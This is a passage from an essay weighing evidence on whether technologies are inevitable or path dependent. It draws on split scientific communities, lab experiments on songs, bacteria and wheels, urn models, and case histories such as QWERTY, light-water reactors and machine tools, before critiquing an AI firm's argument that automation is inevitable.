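With four stages, that is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94. A correlation of 0.93 therefore requires only about four broad stages that every region went through in the same order, with stone flakes in an early stage, for example, and figurines in a much later one. That is a real regularity, but the order within each stage could still vary.

The order of some major inventions varied between societies. People around the Great Lakes of North America hammered natural copper into spear points thousands of years before anyone there made pots. This contradicts Kelly's claim that metalwork always followed pottery even though nothing obvious requires that order. Potters in China were firing vessels about 20,000 years ago, long before anyone there farmed, whereas farmers in the Middle East went without pottery for well over a thousand years. In Peru, people built the large stone platforms of Caral before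 they had any pottery. Smelting follows pottery more reliably, probably because it needs the hot, controlled fires that potters learn to make.

Comparing societies without starting from recurring inventions gives a more trustworthy picture. In 2018 the historian Peter Turchin and a large group of colleagues published data on 414 societies from 30 regions over the past ten thousand years. They combined 51 features into nine measures, such as population, levels of government, money and record-keeping. A single underlying dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so a society that scored high on one measure usually scored high on the others. This is good evidence that large populations, complicated governments and record-keeping tend to go together, but much weaker evidence about particular technologies, because a state can keep its records in ink or, like the Inca, on knotted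 strings. Many of the societies had also learned from their neighbours, so they are not 414 independent cases.

Including Australia in the comparison makes cities look less inevitable than comparing only Mexico and Mesopotamia does. Australians lived largely apart from the rest of the world for tens of thousands of years, and when British settlers arrived in 1788 there were no cities, metal tools or pottery on the continent. Archaeologists disagree about whether some Australians' management of wild plants counts as farming. People in New Guinea, across a shallow strait, had been cultivating crops for about 7,000 years. Climate, suitable plants and small populations may explain the difference better than chance, but this is hard to test because there were only a few isolated continents, and each had different land and animals.

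### Science divided by the First World War

Scientists who lose contact after working together are easier to compare, because they start from the same knowledge. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the First World War split science between the Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Harvard librarians stamped each journal with its arrival date, and these stamps show that one German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 in 1917. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. After the war, Allied scientists kept Germans out of most international conferences, a boycott they formally ended in 1926.

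Iaria and colleagues then examined the references in about 35,000 papers from leading journals. After 1914, citations to recent research from the opposing camp fell by 85 per cent relative to citations to research from the author's own country. This figure is not the fall in the opposing camp's share of citations, because replacing a foreign reference with a domestic one lowers the foreign share and raises the domestic share, which changes the gap between them by twice as much as either share.

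The shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so one can calculate them from the yearly estimates. The opposing camp received about 26 per cent of these citations before the war and about 7 per cent at the lowest point, around the end of it. Over 1915 to 1930 as a whole, its share was roughly half the prewar level. The share probably fell because scientists hadn't seen the other camp's new papers. Hostility doesn't seem to be the main reason, since they went on citing the enemy's prewar papers as before.

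The two camps also began to work on different things. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using software that learns which words occur together, so it rates a title about manifolds as similar to one about topology. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from the author's own country and the most similar one from the opposing camp. After 1914, similarity to the opposing camp fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to the home country, and it did not regain its prewar level until 1930. Papers from neutral countries showed no drop. Leaving out chemistry, the science most involved in making weapons, hardly changed the result.

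This is good evidence that separated scientists soon choose different topics. It is more convincing than a list of parallels because Iaria and colleagues did not select the papers for being similar or different. It is weaker evidence that separation changes what scientists eventually discover, because a camp that neglected a topic in 1918 might have taken it up in 1940 and found the same things.

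Separation also slowed scientists down. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, and after 1914 their output fell by about 30 per cent compared with that of American biologists, who had relied more on American research. So contact between countries can affect when a discovery is made, even if it would eventually be made anyway.

### Soviet and American mathematics

The Soviet Union kept its mathematicians apart from the West for much longer. From 1936 they published almost entirely in Soviet journals, and officials opened their foreign mail. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared what each side was working on in the late 1980s. The Americans published about three times as many papers overall, so if both sides had had the same interests, each field would have had about 0.33 Soviet papers for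 every American one. The actual figure was 1.4 for integral equations and 0.06 for statistics.

Borjas and Doran attribute much of this to individuals who happened to start a tradition. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold opened up further subjects. Americans worked on those subjects much less than the size of their profession would suggest. John Milnor and Raoul Bott started a similar tradition in the United States in the study of manifolds, and nobody in the Soviet Union matched what their students achieved.

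Other differences had little to do with chance. Soviet institutes did less computer science because they had less money for equipment. An American mathematician with long-standing Soviet contacts told Borjas and Doran that Soviet mathematicians avoided statistics because handling sensitive data was politically dangerous. Different governments, as well as different founders, could therefore produce quite different histories of mathematics.

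When contact resumed around 1990, Americans discovered much Soviet research that they had missed. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a visitor told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse also rose to about 40 per cent above their earlier trend.

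Yet Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the Soviet arrivals greatly increased the total output of mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already crossed the border or occurred to people on both sides. Some did occur on both sides. Leonid Kantorovich worked out linear programming, a method of allocating limited resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it again in Washington in 1947. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently founded the theory of NP-completeness, which concerns a large family of problems that are all hard to solve if any one of them is.

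These examples have the same weakness as Merton's list of multiples. As a fairer test, Clancy proposes taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had a Western equivalent.

Soviet and American researchers were never completely isolated from each other either. Organisations in the United States had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but Americans did not always read them. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and translated journals had already reported it.

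### Six teams and one formula

Separated scientists agreed much more closely when they were all working on one well-defined physical problem. During the Second World War, several teams were secretly trying to find out whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Kelly cites the historian Spencer Weart, who found that six of them independently arrived at the same equation, one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union and three in the United States. It is known as the four-factor formula:

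k = η × ε × p × f

Here k is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one, in a reactor so large that none escape. The factor η is the number of neutrons released for each one the fuel absorbs, and ε is a small correction for fissions caused by fast neutrons. The factor p is the fraction of neutrons that slow down without being captured, and f is the fraction of slow neutrons that are absorbed by the fuel rather than by other materials. If k is greater than 1, the reaction can grow. Anyone who follows the neutrons through one generation has to account for the same gains and losses, so it isn't surprising that the teams agreed. They had also all read the same papers on fission in 1939.

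The teams wrote the formula in different notations, and only two of them used it to guide their experiments. In Germany, a measurement with impure graphite suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, which helped steer the project towards heavy water, a much scarcer material. The Americans obtained purer graphite and had a working reactor in December 1942.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

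Experimenters, unlike historians, can choose which groups to keep apart. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

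The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions. In the second, each world listed them in order of popularity, which made the earlier visitors' choices much more conspicuous.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads across all pairs of worlds. A song with 10 per cent of the downloads in one world, 4 per cent in another and 1 per cent in a third would have differences of 6, 3 and 9 points, and so a score of 6. Scores were higher in the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently, and higher still when the songs were listed by popularity. Popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads when people could see what others had chosen.

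Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later cited "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another. A later run with 2,930 people from a very different background had similar results.

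Participants were assigned to worlds at random, so the experiment is stronger evidence of contingency than any comparison of continents. But it concerns popularity rather than invention, since all 48 songs existed from the start. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people see advertisements, read critics and can talk to their friends.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

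In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid with enough glucose for six or seven generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later thaw to let evolution run again from that point. This is as close as anyone has come to carrying out Gould's thought experiment.

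The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. All of them evolved larger cells and grew faster than their ancestors in these conditions. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. But according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years, and after 30 years it was still the only one.

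This could have resulted from one extremely rare mutation, which might have happened in any population at any time. Alternatively, that population might first have acquired other mutations that made the ability easier to evolve. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by restarting thousands of populations from frozen samples of different ages. If a single rare mutation were enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. A handful of the restarted populations did evolve to use citrate, but all of them came from samples taken after about 20,000 generations, so something in the population's history had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

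*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that history can matter in this way when a mutation is useful only in combination with others, which biologists call epistasis. If every mutation had the same effect regardless of what came before it, later steps would not depend on earlier ones. Technologies often depend on each other in the same way, as a tyre, for example, is of little use without a wheel.

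In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich challenged the idea that citrate use was a rare historical event. They grew *E. coli* in conditions that directly favored any ability to live on citrate, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, some in as few as 12 generations. The genetic changes were of the same kind as in Lenski's population. The researchers concluded that the trait had been rare because of how Lenski ran his experiment.

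Both results can be right. Lenski's bacteria received glucose every day, so a weak ability to use citrate gave them little advantage. Leon and colleagues argue that the innovation depended on the bacteria keeping the potential to evolve it until competition subsided. The frozen samples show that history mattered in these conditions, but it mattered much less in the later experiment, where using citrate brought an immediate benefit.

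In other laboratory populations, evolution has depended on history and still produced uniform results. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* also reports frequent contingency, meaning that some mutations help only after certain earlier ones. The outcome may still be quite predictable if nearly every population acquires the earlier mutations, because nearly all of them can then acquire the later ones. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that a virus's history affected its genes but not its observable traits.

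### Fourteen chains of people and a wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that looks more like engineering. Volunteers had to make a wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as quickly as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the settings and speeds from the last two.

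The wheels became considerably faster over the course of the chains, but the last people in the chains understood the physics no better than the first. A wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and how they were balanced when the wheel started to roll. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels improved no more quickly, because most theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory tended to neglect the other.

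Derex and colleagues tested whether technology can improve without understanding, and found that it can if people keep the better of two designs and pass it on. The experiment is weaker evidence that technology is inevitable. Every chain of participants began with the same wheel, weights and goal, so the participants didn't have to invent the wheel or decide that they wanted one.

### Physical and social feedback

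The wheels got faster in separate chains, but the popularity of the same songs differed between separate worlds. One likely reason is that a wheel's measured speed doesn't depend on which chain it is tested in, whereas a song's download count depends on what earlier visitors happened to choose. Songs and wheels differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone proves little. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the conditions for the same songs or the same trait. When Salganik and colleagues let people see each other's choices, the songs' popularity varied more between worlds. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected directly for citrate use, which had evolved in only one of twelve populations in an earlier experiment, it evolved repeatedly.

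Convergence also occurs in nature, on a much larger scale. *Evolution*, an article that defends the predictability of evolution, points out that bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of life, independently evolved rotating motors that drive their tails.

But physical feedback does not help much if the first steps bring no reward. Iron smelting may have been a problem of this kind. Copper melts at 1,085°C, so ancient smelters could collect it as a liquid. Iron melts at 1,538°C, which their furnaces could not reach, so they got a spongy lump full of slag that looked like waste until somebody hammered it while it was hot. People in the Old World may have discovered iron smelting only once or twice, which would make it less surprising that nobody in the Americas did.

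Lenski's experiment with bacteria probably exaggerates how easily technology gets stuck, because people can plan ahead and bacteria can't. A company, for example, can spend ten years on a machine that doesn't work yet. But people can also give up a promising line of work because they expect it to fail.

Most technologies have to work physically and also be accepted by other people. An aeroplane that is too heavy for its engines will fail in every country, but whether an airline buys one that flies well depends partly on which aircraft its pilots and mechanics already know. Participants in the laboratory experiments also didn't have to choose a goal or raise money, and no government could ban their wheel partway through. These experiments can show how copying, luck and rewards work, but not how much each contributed to the railway or the computer.

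Modern technologies also get far fewer separate trials than the songs in the music market experiment did. The song "Lockdown" failed in one of the experiment's worlds and came first in another, but a new aircraft or computer usually enters a single global market, where an early failure may end its chances everywhere.

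## Path dependence: a model and four case histories

When a new machine has only one market in which to succeed, its early sales may matter as much as its design. Economists call a process path dependent if early events lastingly change the probabilities of later outcomes. The best-known model is by the economist Brian Arthur. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations to the version Arthur published in 1989. The idea is easiest to understand with an urn of coloured balls.

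### One red ball and one black ball

Put one red ball and one black ball in an urn. Draw one without looking, return it with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. The colours represent two competing products and each draw is a sale, so the product that has sold more so far is more likely to be bought next.

Suppose the first draw is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance that the second draw is also red is 2/3. If it is, the chance for the third is 3/4. The same reasoning applies if the first draw is black, so the chance that all three draws are the same colour is

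2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

With three tosses of a fair coin, the chance would be only 1/4.

Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, gives the general result. After n draws the urn can have n + 1 compositions, each with probability 1/(n + 1). In a hundred draws, drawing three reds is as likely as drawing fifty. As the draws continue, the share of red balls settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Early draws have the most influence on that value. The first draw moves the red share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while a draw from an urn of a thousand balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

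Mailler also describes choosing a number between 0 and 1 at random, then repeatedly tossing a biased coin that comes up red with that probability. Every sequence of colours is exactly as likely from the coin as from the urn. The coin's bias could represent a product's merit, which exists from the start and which sales only reveal. In the urn, neither colour has any merit. Someone who sees only one sales history therefore can't tell whether the winner was better or luckier, however long the history is. To find out, they would have to run the same contest several times, as Salganik and his colleagues did with songs.

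### When one technology takes everything

In this simple urn the two colours usually share the market. One of them takes all of it if buyers follow the leader more strongly. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, describes a version in which each buyer asks at least three earlier buyers what they chose and copies the majority. If a product has a share x of past sales and the buyer asks three people, the chance that at least two of them own it is

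π(x) = 3x² − 2x³

A product with 60 per cent of past sales gets about 65 per cent of the next ones, and a product with 80 per cent gets about 90. The leader's share therefore tends to keep growing. An evenly split market could stay even only until chance gave one side a lead. In the long run one product almost surely gets the whole market, though we can't tell from the rule which one. Three groups of mathematicians and economists, one of which included Arthur, independently invented this general kind of urn in the early 1980s, which makes the model of path dependence an example of multiple invention.

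Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) uses a different model, in which buyers also have preferences. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, illustrates it with numbers. Half the buyers get a benefit of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the other half get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its benefit to everyone by 1. The two types of buyer arrive in random order, and at first each buys its favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls like a gambler's winnings from tossing coins. But if A gets more than 20 adoptions ahead, its popularity outweighs the preference for B, and everyone buys A from then on, which is called lock-in. On average, it takes a little over 400 buyers for one technology or the other to lock in.

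In Arthur's model, the order in which buyers arrive depends on "historical small events", meaning events outside the observer's knowledge. Somebody who knew when every buyer would arrive could calculate the winner. The outcome is unpredictable because it is sensitive to details that forecasters don't have, even if nothing in nature is random.

A market can lock in to a worse technology even when small events have no effect on the outcome. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers are alike. The benefit of A starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while that of B starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B never gets the adoptions it needs to improve. After 90 adoptions A gives a benefit of 19, whereas B would have given 31. If we replayed this market, A would win every time. People who argue about path dependence often confuse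 the question of whether the winner was the best option with the question of whether something else could have won.

### When the model predicts convergence

Early accidents lose their influence if a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, because builders use up the best dam sites and must move to worse ones. Buyers then turn to whichever technology has fallen behind, and in Arthur's model each ends up with half the market. The same happens if adoption makes no difference to the benefits, because each buyer simply chooses their own favourite and the luck averages out. Even when benefits rise with adoption, two technologies can share the market if the improvements run out before either gets far enough ahead.

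The urn gives a more general rule. According to Franchini, if the urn holds n balls, the expected change in a product's share at the next sale is

(π(x) − x) / (n + 1)

A product's share of total sales tends to rise when its share of new sales is higher than its share of past sales, and to fall when it is lower. If only one share is stable, the market will end up there from any starting point. In the version where buyers copy the majority, the stable shares are 0 and 1, and which one the market reaches depends on its history.

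Convergence also occurs when progress in one technology helps its rival. Mailler explains that if each draw adds some balls of the other colour as well, the share approaches a single value whatever the urn contained at first. Suppose you return each ball with two more of its own colour and one of the other. Even if you start with a million red balls and one black, the red share will approach one half, but it will take about ten million draws to fall to 55 per cent. Better roads and tyres similarly helped steam, electric and petrol cars. This kind of help may make the long-run outcome predictable but leave the early leader ahead for a very long time.

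The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that Arthur's model leaves out people with foresight. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology. They argued that an owner of the better technology, B, could sell it below cost until it caught up, and profit later. Puffert replies that an owner can do this only if they know that B will turn out better, which people rarely know about a new product. Arthur (1989) points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can also strengthen lock-in. If buyers think that A will become the standard, they buy it for that reason, whether or not they are right about its merits.

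### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard typewriter keyboard made path dependence famous. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes's early typewriter kept jamming because its keys were arranged alphabetically. So in 1873 Sholes found an arrangement that made the typebars come up from different directions in most words, and Remington made about a thousand of the machines in its sewing-machine factory. Forty keys can be arranged in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, and other manufacturers sold typewriters with different layouts.

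The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won because of typing lessons. The schools and manuals that first taught eight-finger typing happened to use QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists for them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had it. The layout survived even though the machine that jammed soon disappeared. David also cited experiments in which people typed much better on a keyboard that August Dvorak had introduced in the 1930s, and he concluded that typists were stuck with an inferior standard.

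Liebowitz and Margolis rightly replied in 1990 that these experiments were poor. They cited ergonomic studies that gave Dvorak an advantage of at most 2 to 6 per cent, compared with the reported 35 per cent that Arthur had mentioned in 1983. According to Puffert, the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the advantage at about 10 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited evidence that retraining typists would never recover its cost. They showed that typists on other keyboards had won some of the early speed contests, so one famous QWERTY victory could not explain why QWERTY became the standard.

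The evidence about Dvorak shows that people lose little by using QWERTY. It is much weaker evidence about how QWERTY won, because typing lessons could have led the market to settle on it even if all the keyboards had been equally good. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that other manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but, as Puffert notes, they gave no evidence that any did so when touch-typing was new. Data on how many typists learned from manufacturers at that time, and how many from independent schools, would be better evidence on contingency than another speed test.

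QWERTY is probably a good example of a contingent form, but a world with a different keyboard layout would still have had typewriters and much the same offices.

### Light-water reactors

The choice of nuclear reactor design had larger consequences. The economist Robin Cowan compared three main types in a history published in 1990. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to slow the neutrons and carry away the heat. Heavy-water reactors use water that contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and gas-graphite reactors slow the neutrons with graphite and remove the heat with gas.

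The United States Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose light water for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States could already produce because of its weapons programme. When the American government wanted to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power during the Cold War, it had a design that engineers could quickly adapt. As Puffert summarises Cowan's argument, the political value of speed outweighed the value of finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained more experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next customer. By the end of the 31 years Cowan studied, about 70 per cent of reactors used light water.

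In *History Matters*, Hand simulates this competition with an urn of three colours. He starts with four balls for light water and one for each of the others, and makes thirty draws. In ten runs, light water came first nine times and last once, with shares between 28 and 81 per cent. The simulation illustrates well that a head start usually lasts but sometimes doesn't. It isn't evidence about real reactors. Light water's average share was close to 70 per cent, but the expected final share in this kind of urn equals the initial share, which was already 67 per cent (four balls out of six). Hand calls the size of the head start arbitrary, and his model leaves out the reactors' costs and efficiency.

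Cowan also thought that the other types might have become better than light water if engineers had developed them as much. France began with gas-graphite reactors and switched to light water around 1970. Britain kept using gas cooling for longer, had long delays with its second generation of reactors, and then chose light water for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Canada developed a heavy-water reactor that has worked well for decades. The French and British decisions count only somewhat against Cowan's view, because both countries were comparing their own designs with one that the Americans had already spent heavily to improve.

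Light water's dominance therefore probably depended on the Navy, but it is unclear whether the world got a worse reactor as a result. Changing the outcome would have meant altering a major military project or the Cold War policy that made speed so valuable, a much bigger change than teaching some typists on a different keyboard. A field can also favour whatever suits its existing equipment, as in what the AI researcher Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

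### The bicycle and its users

Arthur took the designs and the buyers' preferences as given. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a method for finding out where preferences come from. They thought determinism was an illusion of hindsight, because people looking back from a successful design easily mistake the path that led to it for the only possible one.

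Pinch and Bijker begin by identifying the relevant social groups, meaning people who see an artefact in the same way. A group can include manufacturers, users or people who want to ban it. The penny-farthing, a bicycle with a very large front wheel, appealed to fit young men with money, who enjoyed its speed and the chance to show off. Many women and older men considered it dangerous, and it was almost impossible to ride in a long skirt. Whether it was a good bicycle therefore depended on which group was judging it. The groups wanted different problems solved, and designers responded with tricycles, smaller wheels and other changes.

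The disagreement ends when one design and one understanding of it become standard, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. Sometimes an advertisement persuades people that a problem no longer exists. The makers of the Facile, a lower bicycle, told customers that it was almost absolutely safe. At other times a design solves a different problem. Air-filled tyres first appealed to people who wanted a smoother ride, while many others thought them ugly and troublesome. Once cyclists began to win races on them, people wanted them for speed, and opposition faded.

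Pinch and Bijker want historians to explain successful and failed technologies in the same way. A historian who says that the modern bicycle won because it was better, and that the penny-farthing lasted because of fashion, is judging both by the standards of the people who preferred the modern one. Pinch and Bijker's advice would improve many histories of technology.

But some of the story depends on mechanics. The pedals of a penny-farthing turn the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moves the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. With a chain that turns the rear wheel slightly more than twice for each turn of the pedals, a 70-centimetre wheel goes just as far. Once manufacturers could make reliable chains, riders no longer had to choose between speed and safety. Designers looked for such a machine because of what the groups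 wanted, but they needed the chain to satisfy nearly all of them with one design.

Social groups could still rule out designs that worked. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the one-hour cycling record on a recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals while leaning back. The international cycling federation responded in 1934 by defining racing bicycles in a way that excluded recumbents. Racing cyclists therefore had little reason to develop them, although they are often faster on flat roads.

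### Noble's machine tools

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described a case with more conflict, the automation of machine tools such as lathes and milling machines in the United States after the Second World War. Engineers developed two methods. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape so that it could repeat them. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on the tape as numbers, so no machinist had to make the part first.

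Numerical control won out over record-playback. John Parsons, who made helicopter blades in Michigan, had the initial idea, and the Air Force funded its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1949. The Air Force later bought about a hundred numerically controlled machines for its contractors. General Electric and others had working record-playback machines in the late 1940s but did little to develop them further.

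Noble's explanation is that managers wanted control over their workforce. Record-playback still depended on the machinist's skill, while numerical control moved many decisions from the workshop to the office. This mattered to managers who had just been through the great strikes of 1945 and 1946. Noble also thought that military officers and university engineers both preferred systems that left as little as possible to the worker.

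The technical reply is that aircraft makers needed shapes that no machinist could cut accurately by hand. Record-playback can only repeat what a machinist has already done, whereas a programmer can calculate a curved surface from an equation. This argument is strong for aircraft parts but weak for the many small workshops that made simple parts and couldn't afford early numerical control. Record-playback might have been good enough for those workshops, but hardly anyone developed it into a product they could buy.

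The two explanations are hard to separate because the customer with the most money also had the work that suited numerical control best. The history of industrial robots suggests that a desire for control was not enough to decide the outcome. From the early 1960s, car makers bought robots that workers taught by guiding the arm through its task, so managers evidently accepted recorded movements where they worked. But the method's success with robots also makes it harder to dismiss record-playback as a technical dead end.

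How firms used numerical control also varied. Researchers who compared British and West German factories around 1980 found that German firms more often let machinists write or change the programs. If they were right, numerical control did not require managers to take programming away from the workshop. Noble's evidence is probably better for how American firms used the technology than for why it won. Its success seems to have owed more to the Air Force's money and demand for complicated parts.

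### Winner's criticism

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner complained that the constructivists explained how a technology came about but paid little attention to its effects on people. He said they studied the groups that took part in the argument over a design and overlooked those who had no say. They also declined to judge whether one outcome was better than another, which in his view made their work of little use to anyone who had to decide about a technology.

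Two of Winner's objections have opposite implications for contingency. He says constructivists leave out the options that nobody was in a position to propose. If there were many of these, technology could have taken more paths than constructivist histories suggest. He also says they concentrate on each group's immediate aims and neglect deeper economic and cultural causes. If such causes shaped every group's aims, replacing one group with another might have made little difference, and there were fewer real alternatives than the histories suggest.

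Noble avoids some of this criticism because he starts with unequal power and says who lost. Pinch and Bijker could reply that they set out to explain how designs settle, a reasonable question, though not the most important one. Their approach also allows for a settled understanding of a technology to change. In the 1890s many people saw the motor car as a clean alternative to the horse, but by the 1960s it had become a major source of pollution. By then the car was harder to change than people's opinion of it, because roads, factories and suburbs had given it technological momentum.

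### The alternative that nobody observed

Nobody observed what would have happened if the losing technology in any of these cases had won. Record-playback machines never had thirty years of development, and no country taught its first touch-typists on a different keyboard. A barely developed rival usually looks worse than the technology engineers chose, but an author can make a rival look better by imagining it without its faults. Cowan's claim about reactors and the technical case against Noble both depend on judgements about machines that nobody built.

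A plausible mechanism is not enough to fill this gap. Arthur once suggested that the VHS video recorder beat Betamax because rental shops stocked more films for whichever system had more users. Puffert reports that Michael Cusumano and two colleagues later checked the dates and found that VHS already had a strong lead before film rental became important. The shops did have the effect Arthur described, and it helps explain why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax. But someone who knew only the model and the winner could easily have missed that the lead came first.

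Historians also don't pick their cases at random. They write about contests that left records, and QWERTY became famous because it looked like a mistake. We can't use four such cases to estimate how often the path affects the outcome, for much the same reason that we can't use Merton's list of multiples to estimate how often inventors repeat each other's work.

Railway gauges come closer to a fair test because different regions made separate choices. George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from a mining tramway near Newcastle. The engineers who competed with him to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, although Puffert says that most engineers have preferred something wider. Spain, India and the countries of the former Soviet Union have extensive networks with other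 gauges, and Australia has three regional standards. These networks all work, which is good evidence that physics did not determine the gauge within a fairly wide range.

North America had six widely used gauges in the 1870s, but its networks were connected, and they soon converged on one gauge as traffic between regions grew. Puffert finds that countries that have resolved such differences always settled on one of the earliest gauges. Travellers and shippers needed a common standard, but that need did not determine which gauge was adopted.

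### Clancy's judgement

Clancy asked whether technologies were inevitable because he wanted to know how much governments could steer innovation. He thinks small-scale replays of history show that path dependence is at least noticeable. He also bases his case for strong path dependence on the number of possible combinations of technologies.

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) gives an idea of how large that number is. It studies American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that the patent office assigns to the technologies in each invention. There are about 161,000 codes, which allow about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion sets of three, but the office had granted only about eight million patents by 2010. About 60 per cent of patents introduced a new combination of codes and the rest reused an old one, a ratio that stayed about the same for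 nearly two centuries.

These numbers don't show that inventors have missed something good, though they make it easy to believe. Youn and colleagues point out that most combinations, such as a toothbrush that makes espresso, would be useless. Clancy accepts this limit and adds that people may reach the same few regularities of nature by many routes. For example, anyone who experiments long enough with magnets and wires should discover that moving one near the other produces a current, whether they began with telegraphs or with a compass. He also notes that in some models, inventors who can look ahead achieve exponential growth even though the share of useful combinations shrinks.

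The case histories support Clancy's view that the details of technologies depend on the path. They provide little evidence about his suspicion that the major paradigms will appear eventually, because each concerns which keyboard, reactor, bicycle or machine tool people adopted, not whether the typewriter or nuclear power would have appeared in a different history. On that question, Clancy has to rely on evidence such as repeated inventions and societies that developed separately.

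Predicting that a technology will arrive eventually is also of little use to anyone who has to plan. A thirty-year delay may hardly matter to historians a thousand years later, but many people will work their whole careers without the technology. Governments, scientists and companies have sometimes deliberately tried to cause such delays.

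## Attempts to stop or slow a technology

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people can delay a technology but not stop it. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor, whatever barriers people put in its way. Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy, and it sells AI developers simulated work tasks for training their models. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company. Mechanize benefits if engineers believe that somebody will automate every job anyway. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it gives readers good reason to check it.

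The argument has five steps:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, and people usually make them soon after the earlier ones are in place.
2. Most problems have only one efficient solution, so societies with the same problems end up with the same technologies.
3. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and nothing else does its job, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers will offer such an advantage, and AI that merely assists them won't be an adequate substitute.
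5. Therefore somebody will automate virtually all jobs, whatever anyone decides now.

For the first two steps, Barnett and colleagues rely mostly on repeated inventions and on the resemblance between Aztec and Spanish society. Both are weaker evidence than they look. They add that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and that OpenAI trained it in 2022. But one short wait is little evidence of how long such waits usually last. Even if inventors always moved quickly, societies might still decline to use what they could build, so the conclusion depends on the third and fourth steps.

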